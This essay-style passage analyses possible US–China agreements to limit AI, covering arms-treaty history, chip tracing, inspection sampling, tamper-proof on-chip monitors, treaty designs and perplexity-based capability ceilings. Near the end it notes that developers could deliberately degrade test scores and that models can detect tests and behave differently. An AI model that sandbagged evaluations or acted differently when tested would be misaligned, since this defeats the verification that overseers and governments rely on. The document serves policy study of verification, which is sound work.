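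Inspections stopped well before the treaty expired. The COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020, and the war in Ukraine hindered efforts to restart them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Each side then had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

No agreement has replaced New START. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no reply, according to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Trump administration wants China included in any new deal. China objects that its arsenal is far smaller than those of Russia and the United States, which hold about 86 per cent of the world's warheads. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into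 account. France said in March 2026 that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same pledge in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. But Reagan and Gorbachev's negotiators were already meeting regularly in Geneva.

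### When states reach agreements, and when they last

Two sides may fail to reach an agreement because inspections would expose too much, or because one of them does not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that discussing enforcement makes sense only once both sides are open to an agreement in principle.

Vaynman argues that rivals are most likely to sign an arms treaty when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure of its intentions. An invented example shows why. Suppose a country gains 4 from a deal with an honest partner. It loses 10 if the partner cheats and there are no inspections, but only 1 if there are. The inspections themselves reduce its payoff by 1.

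| Chance that the partner is honest | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.6 | −1.5 | No deal |
| 50% | −3 | 0.5 | A deal with inspections |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.5 | Restraint without inspections |

A government that is almost certain its rival would cheat refuses any deal. If a new leader in the rival country raises the chance of compliance to 50 per cent, a deal with thorough inspections becomes worth the risk. Friendly states can also sign a deal when they begin to doubt each other, because they may then want a written agreement and some exchange of information instead of an informal understanding.

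The INF Treaty fits this theory well, because American officials were uncertain about Gorbachev. The 1972 agreements fit less obviously, since Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for eight years by then. If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Beijing or Washington could make an AI agreement possible before anyone knew whether the new leader was more trustworthy.

There is less research on what makes arms treaties last, but studies of ceasefires offer some help. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) found that ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 lasted longer when their terms included measures such as demilitarised zones and outside monitors, even though the parties tended to adopt stronger terms in the more difficult cases. This suggests that an agreement's design matters, though keeping two armies apart is simpler than limiting a technology.

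Open withdrawal ended more of the treaties above than secret cheating did. The Washington Treaty required two years' notice, the ABM and INF treaties six months, and the NPT three months. Six months is short compared with the time needed to build a missile defence, but a country could transform its AI in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need a notice period longer than the other parties would take to restart their own programmes.

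### Did the treaties only record what states already wanted?

Governments usually sign only what they are willing to do, so good compliance may prove little about whether a treaty restrained anyone. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that states often comply because treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Vaynman acknowledges that some scholars and officials hold a similar view but does not try to settle the debate. The American renunciation of biological weapons is a clear example in favour of this view.

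The best evidence that arms treaties restrained governments is what those governments did after leaving them. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. It began installing interceptors in Alaska two years after leaving the ABM Treaty, and Japan started building the *Yamato* within a year of leaving the Washington Treaty. The treaties had kept these governments from building or testing weapons they wanted, at least for a time, but the governments left when they wanted the weapons badly enough.

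Statistical evidence also indicates that the NPT probably had some effect of its own on whether countries sought nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to seek them, even after accounting for the fact that countries without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join. The finding is uncertain because they could not run an experiment and a country's private ambitions are hard to measure.

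Hawkish critics object that the restraint is one-sided. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (August 2026) says that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider vital to their goals. The United States took five years to withdraw from the INF Treaty after alleging a violation, which supports the complaint about slow responses. A response that slow to a violation of an AI agreement would probably come far too late. The claim about hostile states is too broad, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty.

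### Agreements made while the balance was failing

The Baruch Plan is the only clear attempt to reach agreement while one country had a weapon its rival could not match, and it failed. SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all came when each side could already destroy the other. By the time the INF Treaty was signed in 1987, the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Moscow gave up many more missiles under the treaty than Washington did. It could safely do so because its long-range missiles still protected it from attack.

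The Washington Naval Treaty is a partial exception. The United States had the industry to outbuild Britain and Japan but accepted equality with Britain instead. That is encouraging because it means a country with a good chance of winning a race may agree to stop early. But Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet, so the Americans gave up less than their industrial strength suggests.

One failure and one partial success are very little evidence, since any single attempt could easily fail even if such agreements succeeded half the time. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly treat the Baruch Plan as one observation that a single large shock might have changed, and they recommend studying how officials reasoned rather than drawing conclusions from the result alone. These seven cases can't provide a general success rate either, because most failed negotiations leave no famous treaty or plan behind.

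Past arms treaties suggest that rivals can agree to limits when neither expects the other to gain a decisive advantage soon and both can count what they are limiting. Nobody has yet shown that two great powers can halt an arms race that one of them expects to win outright.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Four of these seven agreements dealt only with nuclear weapons, as did the Baruch Plan, so nuclear history is the obvious model for an AI treaty. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, and much of the criticism she reports concerns differences between nuclear technology and AI.

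Nuclear treaties relied on large objects that outsiders could count, such as launchers and bombers, whereas AI models are files that can be copied without leaving a trace visible from space. But governments' choices also made some of the nuclear objects easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and civilian space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. Governments could separate military from civilian AI in a similar way, for example by running them on different hardware.

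Bomb material is also scarce. Enriching uranium or making plutonium requires special plants, and a country that loses its supply cannot build more bombs. Many writers compare advanced chips with uranium because they are scarce too. But Hatz notes that chips do not give off radiation that could help inspectors find them, and that nothing in nuclear technology closely resembles releasing a trained model.

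Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades and had few commercial users to consider, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it to millions of customers. This difference also affects inspection. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept IAEA inspections because an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces. Inspecting a leading AI company would reveal much more.

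A nuclear test is hard to conceal because seismographs around the world can detect the explosion, and the destruction of Hiroshima showed people what the weapon could do. But a laboratory can test a dangerous AI system inside an ordinary data centre, and experts may disagree about what the results mean. An AI disaster might create a consensus about the danger, but it would be far better to reach an agreement before one happens.

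A less familiar but perhaps even more important difference is that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, for war or for business. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can retaliate after any attack. A country with 1,550 deployed warheads gains little safety from another hundred, so it can accept a limit. A limit on AI would be harder to maintain unless both sides feared the more capable systems it prohibited.

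Some differences between 1946 and today favour an agreement on AI. The Americans and Soviets knew less about each other then than today's great powers do, and Zaidi and Dafoe also consider that rivalry to have been much closer to zero-sum. Relations between Washington and Beijing have had bad years since they wrote this in 2021. But Chinese and American companies still publish a great deal of their research, so each side can follow the other's progress without the spies that Stalin's scientists needed.

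Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify proposals likely to fail and makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Her method somewhat favours this conclusion, since she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who thought the comparison worthless had less reason to write them. Her point about identifying proposals likely to fail is still persuasive, because the failure of the Baruch Plan is instructive even for someone who doubts that AI resembles the atomic bomb.

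Biology is often a closer comparison to AI than nuclear physics is when the problem is checking what a laboratory is doing. The same biology laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, the work is commercially valuable, and the dangerous product can copy itself. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on inspections, which is a discouraging precedent for AI. But AI is easier to monitor than biology in one way, because training the most capable models still takes enormous data centres that satellites can see.

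## Agreements that limit computing power

A compute agreement limits or monitors chips, data centres or the size of training runs. Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty take this form because inspectors can count chips, a frontier developer needs many thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what AI systems can do, but their draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

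### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train leading models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The nearest Chinese equivalents are Huawei, which designs chips, and SMIC, which makes them. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by the economist Barry Eichengreen and two other Berkeley professors. ASML depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

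States can control new chips at several points in this chain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new chip factories, restricting the machines and materials that factories need, and inspecting factories to check that they make only an agreed number of chips or only authorised designs. The United States and China also have some leverage over each other, since American partners supply the machines and China refines most of the rare earths.

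The number of chip designers is growing. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced its Maia 300 chip in October 2026 and plans large-scale use from 2027, and that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have or plan their own chips. A register of Nvidia products alone would therefore miss a growing share of the world's computing power. Counting chips as they leave the factory would be better, because there are still very few advanced factories. China is also trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home. If it succeeds, foreign suppliers will no longer be able to stop its chip production by withholding machines, and an agreement will depend much more on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

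### How many chips a training run needs

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing AI chips. It can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so it performs only about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²¹ useful operations per chip. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and one of 10²⁴ needs about 320. The table is based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

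| Size of run (operations) | Comparison | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts here in the MIRI draft | 3 | 5 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | The MIRI draft bans anything larger | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | Five times GPT-4 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000. A site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. So if a violator is willing to take a year, the lowest cap that foreign governments could check without the host country's help is about 10²⁶.

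Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ operations would take 320 chips, which would fit in one room of an ordinary building and use less power than many factories. Satellites would not find them, so the search would depend on sales records, inspectors and the host country's own police. A lower cap gives more protection against dangerous models, but it requires each side to place more trust in the other's domestic enforcement.

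The MIRI draft would address this gap by limiting any unmonitored group of chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the useful speed above, 16 chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues say the same chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about a week, but that assumes full rated speed, and 18 days is more realistic.

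### Checking where the chips are

Verifiers have to establish where the chips are and what they are being used for. Governments could start locating chips almost immediately, but some parts of checking their use still need research.

| Check | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who holds each new chip | Could start now, but older chips need tracing |
| Data-centre declarations | Where each state says its chips are | Could start now |
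| Power and satellite monitoring | Large undeclared sites | In use |
| Inspection | Whether the declarations are true | Could start once states admit inspectors |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Simple versions need about a year |
| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip has done, and where | Probably years away for use between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden projects | In use, but unreliable |

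Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, move it to a declared site if necessary, and register the chips' type, number and location. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could report chips as scrapped and keep them.

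*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much access they require. Inspections, for example, require the suspected country's permission, but satellite monitoring does not. States can therefore start monitoring one another before they sign an agreement, and use what they learn to decide which declarations to believe.

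Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site has registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the site doesn't know in advance which chips the inspector will choose, and the inspector arrives before anyone can move the chips back. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

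*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares inspections of this kind with chips that could report their own location. Inspections could start immediately but need physical access, while location checks would work at a distance but need new technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. But it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. This gap is significant because a compute agreement might slow the development of new military AI without revealing how armed forces use what they already have.

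### Checking what the chips are doing

Developers use the same kinds of chip to train a model and to run it (inference), but an outside observer can tell the two apart by the data the chips send. During training, groups of chips constantly send one another large updates to the model's internal numbers, while during inference they mostly send short pieces of text. An agreement that allowed only inference could remove or slow the connections that training needs.

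*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that a government with one year to prepare could securely remove the fast connections and limit the remaining ones to 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with a trillion internal numbers (at eight bits each) would take about two and a half years. Developers can compress updates greatly, so the limit would slow training but not prevent it.

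Inspectors can also take a random sample of a data centre's outputs and rerun the approved model to see whether it produces the same ones. If they check one output in a million, an operator that faked three million would have about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates this method as probably feasible within a year, though operators might still hide information in the traffic. It rates wiping the chips' memory between jobs as less promising, because inspectors would have to be sure of erasing more than 99.99 per cent of it.

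Repeating the work can expose customers' questions and the developer's methods. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography, to show that an approved model produced an output without revealing anything else, but these proofs need far more computing than the original task. Checking only a tiny sample might make them practical.

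Verification is easier if an agreement bans large-scale training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the money and political effort into verifying such a ban. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Governments that want to slow progress rather than stop it would need this kind of verification.

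### An inspector inside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor to verify how the chip is used. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could use a secret key to sign a statement about the chip's work. It could also combine statements from thousands of chips to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the exact size or the method to the other side.

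If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that could enforce rules by blocking large jobs that lack a licence, or by shutting down if its owner missed a required update, due about every three months.

Rivals would have to trust the device, but each would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two blocs could each design and make their own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs disagreed. Each bloc could also make its own case, with one nested inside the other. This might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished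 devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that mechanisms able to resist a state that feared getting caught would take two to five years to develop. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, and thought that refitting existing chips might take another one or two years. By those estimates, FlexHEG would be ready three to seven years after serious work began, which is too late for an agreement that has to start soon.

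The enforcing version is also politically difficult. If several states had to approve each licence, a rival could shut down much of a country's economy by refusing, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that. A version that only reports what happened and lets governments decide how to respond seems much more realistic.

### People who might talk

Hidden projects also need skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, so governments could notice if many of them disappeared from public work. They propose interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers and continued spying. The FlexHEG paper likewise predicts that national intelligence agencies would look for violations and report them to an international body, as they now do with nuclear programmes.

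Suppose a secret project employs 500 people, each of whom independently has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of exposing it. The project then has about a 92 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.05 per cent, the project's chance falls to 22 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be much better at exposing secret projects in an open society than in a closed one. An American government would have to rely more on its spies in China than China would on its spies in America, so it may see an agreement as unequal.

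The research institute IFP recommends setting up test sites for verification equipment, holding prize competitions and building one fully verifiable data centre. Governments could do all of this before negotiating a treaty. A working site would also show how much the checks cost and which secrets they reveal, which nobody can learn from designs on paper.

### Three designs

The MIRI draft has the lowest limits. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly, so nobody could recall them. The draft therefore bans further training of older models if it uses more than 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list.

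An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run it from day to day, and its director could tighten the limits alone for 30 days in an emergency. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the council approves surprise inspections, the consensus rule appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. It would be safer if an inspection went ahead unless both countries objected.

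The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different agreement called Plan A. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a story in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them all to audited data centres called whitesites. The group thinks the monitoring devices for these sites would take one or two years to prepare.

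Plan A stops AI progress only briefly. In the early 2030s, companies resume training more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when the models roughly match the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment inside guarded sites. Each country would put its newest data centres where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, so a government that broke it would risk losing the equipment it needed to win. This deterrent depends on a willingness to attack a nuclear power, and doubts about that willingness also make threats of sabotage hard to believe.

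In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause." Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Some of the new chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Few companies want chips with built-in models today because models go out of date quickly, but the pause would remove that problem. As the new chips arrived, states would retire the old ones.

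| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No new training above 10²⁴ operations | All but a few chips in audited sites, with a shared ceiling on capability | No new chips that can train frontier models |
| Parties | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, with other states as observers that accept the rules | Global, relying heavily on states in the chip supply chain |
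| Main checks | Chip registers, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Joint control of chip supply, auditors, monitoring devices | Control of chip production, lithography machines and rare earths |
| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | The other side can reach the violator's newest data centres | Suppliers can withhold machines and materials |
| Planned end | When development is safe, perhaps after decades | Around 2040 | After about ten years |

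Of the three designs, the hardwired pause lengthens breakout time the most. Under the other two, a government that left the agreement would still have chips that could train a dangerous model. Under the hardwired pause, states would have retired those chips, so a violator would first have to manufacture more. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more if states dismantled both the chips and the supply chain. The hardwired pause keeps factories running, so it would give much less warning, though probably still more than an agreement that leaves training chips in place.

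But the transition would be difficult. Inspectors would still have to check the old chips until they were gone, as under any other design. China might also object that America's partners make the best chips and could restart production faster if the pause ended. Negotiators could reduce this problem by putting inspectors in every advanced factory from the start, so that neither side could restart without the other knowing.

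### Better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at a fixed cap could do what would have taken 27 times as much computing with the original methods. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the figure would be 216. Better algorithms also let a violator use fewer chips, as this table shows for a run that would take 32,000 chips when the agreement is signed.

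| Years since signing | Effective compute under the cap, at 3 times a year | Chips a violator needs | Effective compute under the cap, at 6 times a year | Chips a violator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32,000 | 1 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 10,700 | 6 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 9 | 3,600 | 36 | 890 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,200 | 216 | 150 |

At the slower rate, this project would need only about 10,000 chips after roughly a year, few enough that intelligence services might fail to find it. At the faster rate, it would reach that size in about eight months. Sudden advances are also possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

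A compute agreement would probably slow this erosion, because researchers need many chips to test new algorithms at scale. In the online debate about the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter guessed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another guessed that strict limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years even if research on algorithms continued. A third feared that someone would discover a method that needs only modest hardware, and limits on data centres would not protect against that.

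The simplest remedy is to lower the cap regularly. To offset a threefold annual improvement, the MIRI limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to below 4 × 10²² within three years, and the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would fall to less than one. Governments would then have to monitor single chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. Lowering the cap therefore works for a few years at most, unless the agreement also slows research.

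Scher and colleagues would slow algorithmic progress by banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But a researcher can have a new idea without using a data centre, and a ban broad enough to cover such ideas would affect many harmless projects. Kokotajlo adds that restricting what researchers can tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but it calls for the research itself to be public.

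Secrecy could also make an agreement less stable. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret and suspect the other of doing so. If the algorithm were public, they would have to worry about everyone else too. Neither secrecy nor publication solves the problem once such an algorithm exists. Limiting the large experiments that produce most advances therefore makes more sense than policing every conversation between researchers, although it would not prevent small-scale discoveries.

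### Chips that nobody declares

Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden rather than on their share of the total. If a country had 2 million H100-class chips, the untraced 1.5 per cent would be 30,000 chips, enough for a training run of nearly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If it had 20 million, the 300,000 hidden chips could complete a run almost twice the size of Grok 4's in the same time.

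If a violator put all its hidden chips in one building, the site would probably attract attention, because 30,000 chips would use more than 40 megawatts. Spreading them over many smaller sites would slow training and involve more people who might reveal the project. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that a project using the hidden chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is one reason the agreement it proposes has a time limit. But the estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and unexpectedly fast progress would make the hidden chips dangerous much sooner.

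The main remedy is to trace chips early. Governments can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' records, and question the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues reject a purely voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume that the other was leaving chips off it. Tracing gets harder as the number of chips grows, so registering new chips now would make a later agreement more reliable, even if neither government is ready to limit their use.

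### Progress from running models

A cap on training is less useful if AI improves mainly by running existing models. Models can solve harder problems when they use more computing power for each answer. They can also write training data for their successors and do much of the research needed to build them. Under the hardwired pause, a laboratory might use inference-only chips for these tasks and save the results until it could train again. The pause would still stop it from training the next model, but the race might resume from a much more advanced position.

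*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, suggests rules for this problem, initially for American companies. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. A company with 100,000 H100-class chips could then use 5,000 of them that way, still enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, not far below GPT-4's.

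Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data that other companies' AI had produced, because otherwise a customer could do the forbidden work for them. Auditors with internal access like a privileged employee's would check how each company used its chips. They would see far more than inspectors who only counted hardware, so rival governments would find these rules much harder to accept than American companies would.

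The same proposal includes a rule that AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow the feedback between one generation of AI and the next, and have the greatest effect if that feedback were strong. To enforce it, auditors would have to judge whether a model was helping with AI research or with ordinary programming, which they could not determine by counting chips.

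## Agreements that limit or share capabilities

Capability agreements limit what AI systems may be able to do or how states may use them. They directly address governments' fears about what a rival's AI can do. Unlike a fixed cap on compute, a capability limit does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it still prohibits an overly capable model that took little compute to train. But governments can count a rival's chips, whereas nobody can check a capability limit without access to the model.

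| Term | Example | Fear it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on general capability | No model above an agreed level | A rival's decisive advantage, loss of control | How many copies each side runs |
| Ban on an ability | No model that can help a novice make a biological weapon | Terrorism, or one new kind of weapon | Every other ability |
| Ban on a use | No AI control of nuclear launch | Accidental war | A general lead |
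| Shared access or joint development | Every member can use the best model | Being left behind | Who controls the project |

### How to measure a ceiling

People in the industry often call capability ceilings "pacing". AI Futures Project takes this to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

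In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a short word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) gives the formula −log₂ p for converting the probability p of the token that actually came next into bits of surprise. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two and 1/8 gives three.

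Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The total surprise is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits, or 2 bits per token on average. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, which is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is a model's average surprise at the text it predicts. On its main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and its recent models score below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go below a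 common limit on this score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

Pachocki's proposal is for companies, but states could use the same measure, perplexity. It reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and a developer can track it during training and stop before reaching a limit. The measure has several weaknesses, most of which he concedes.

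Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. If another developer's software split the same text into eight tokens instead of four, the total surprise could still be 8 bits, but the average would fall to 1 bit and the perplexity from 4 to 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a comparison that ignored this would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes solves this particular problem. If the text is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.4 bits per byte.

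The test text also matters. OpenAI's figures measure how well models predict its internal code, which Pachocki says is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test, about level with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the comparison works because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with the Chinese government, so a treaty would need a new test text that both sides trusted and neither had trained on.

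Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had little better perplexity than GPT-4, despite coming out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. A limit just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

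Finally, no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.6, an improvement from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a third of the avoidable surprise, while one from 0.7 to 0.65 removes half. OpenAI expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a slight error in setting or measuring the limit would matter more as models approach that score.

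A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he agrees that deliberately lowering a score on a known test is trivial. Perplexity is therefore more useful for tracking one developer's models over time, as an early warning, than as the only test of whether a model is legal.

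### Why capability is harder to check than compute

Inspectors have to run a model to measure its capability. They also have to know that it is the developer's best model, that their tests have shown everything it can do, and that nobody has hidden a better one elsewhere. Only the search for hidden models can rely mainly on tracking chips. A capability ceiling therefore needs much of the verification that a compute agreement needs, as well as ways to test models thoroughly and confirm that they are the developers' best.

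Inspectors can show that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts, inspectors who try 100 times have about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. Its owner could try a million times, or find better instructions and tools. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently during them.

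Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Two governments could therefore inspect the same model honestly and still disagree about whether it exceeded the ceiling.

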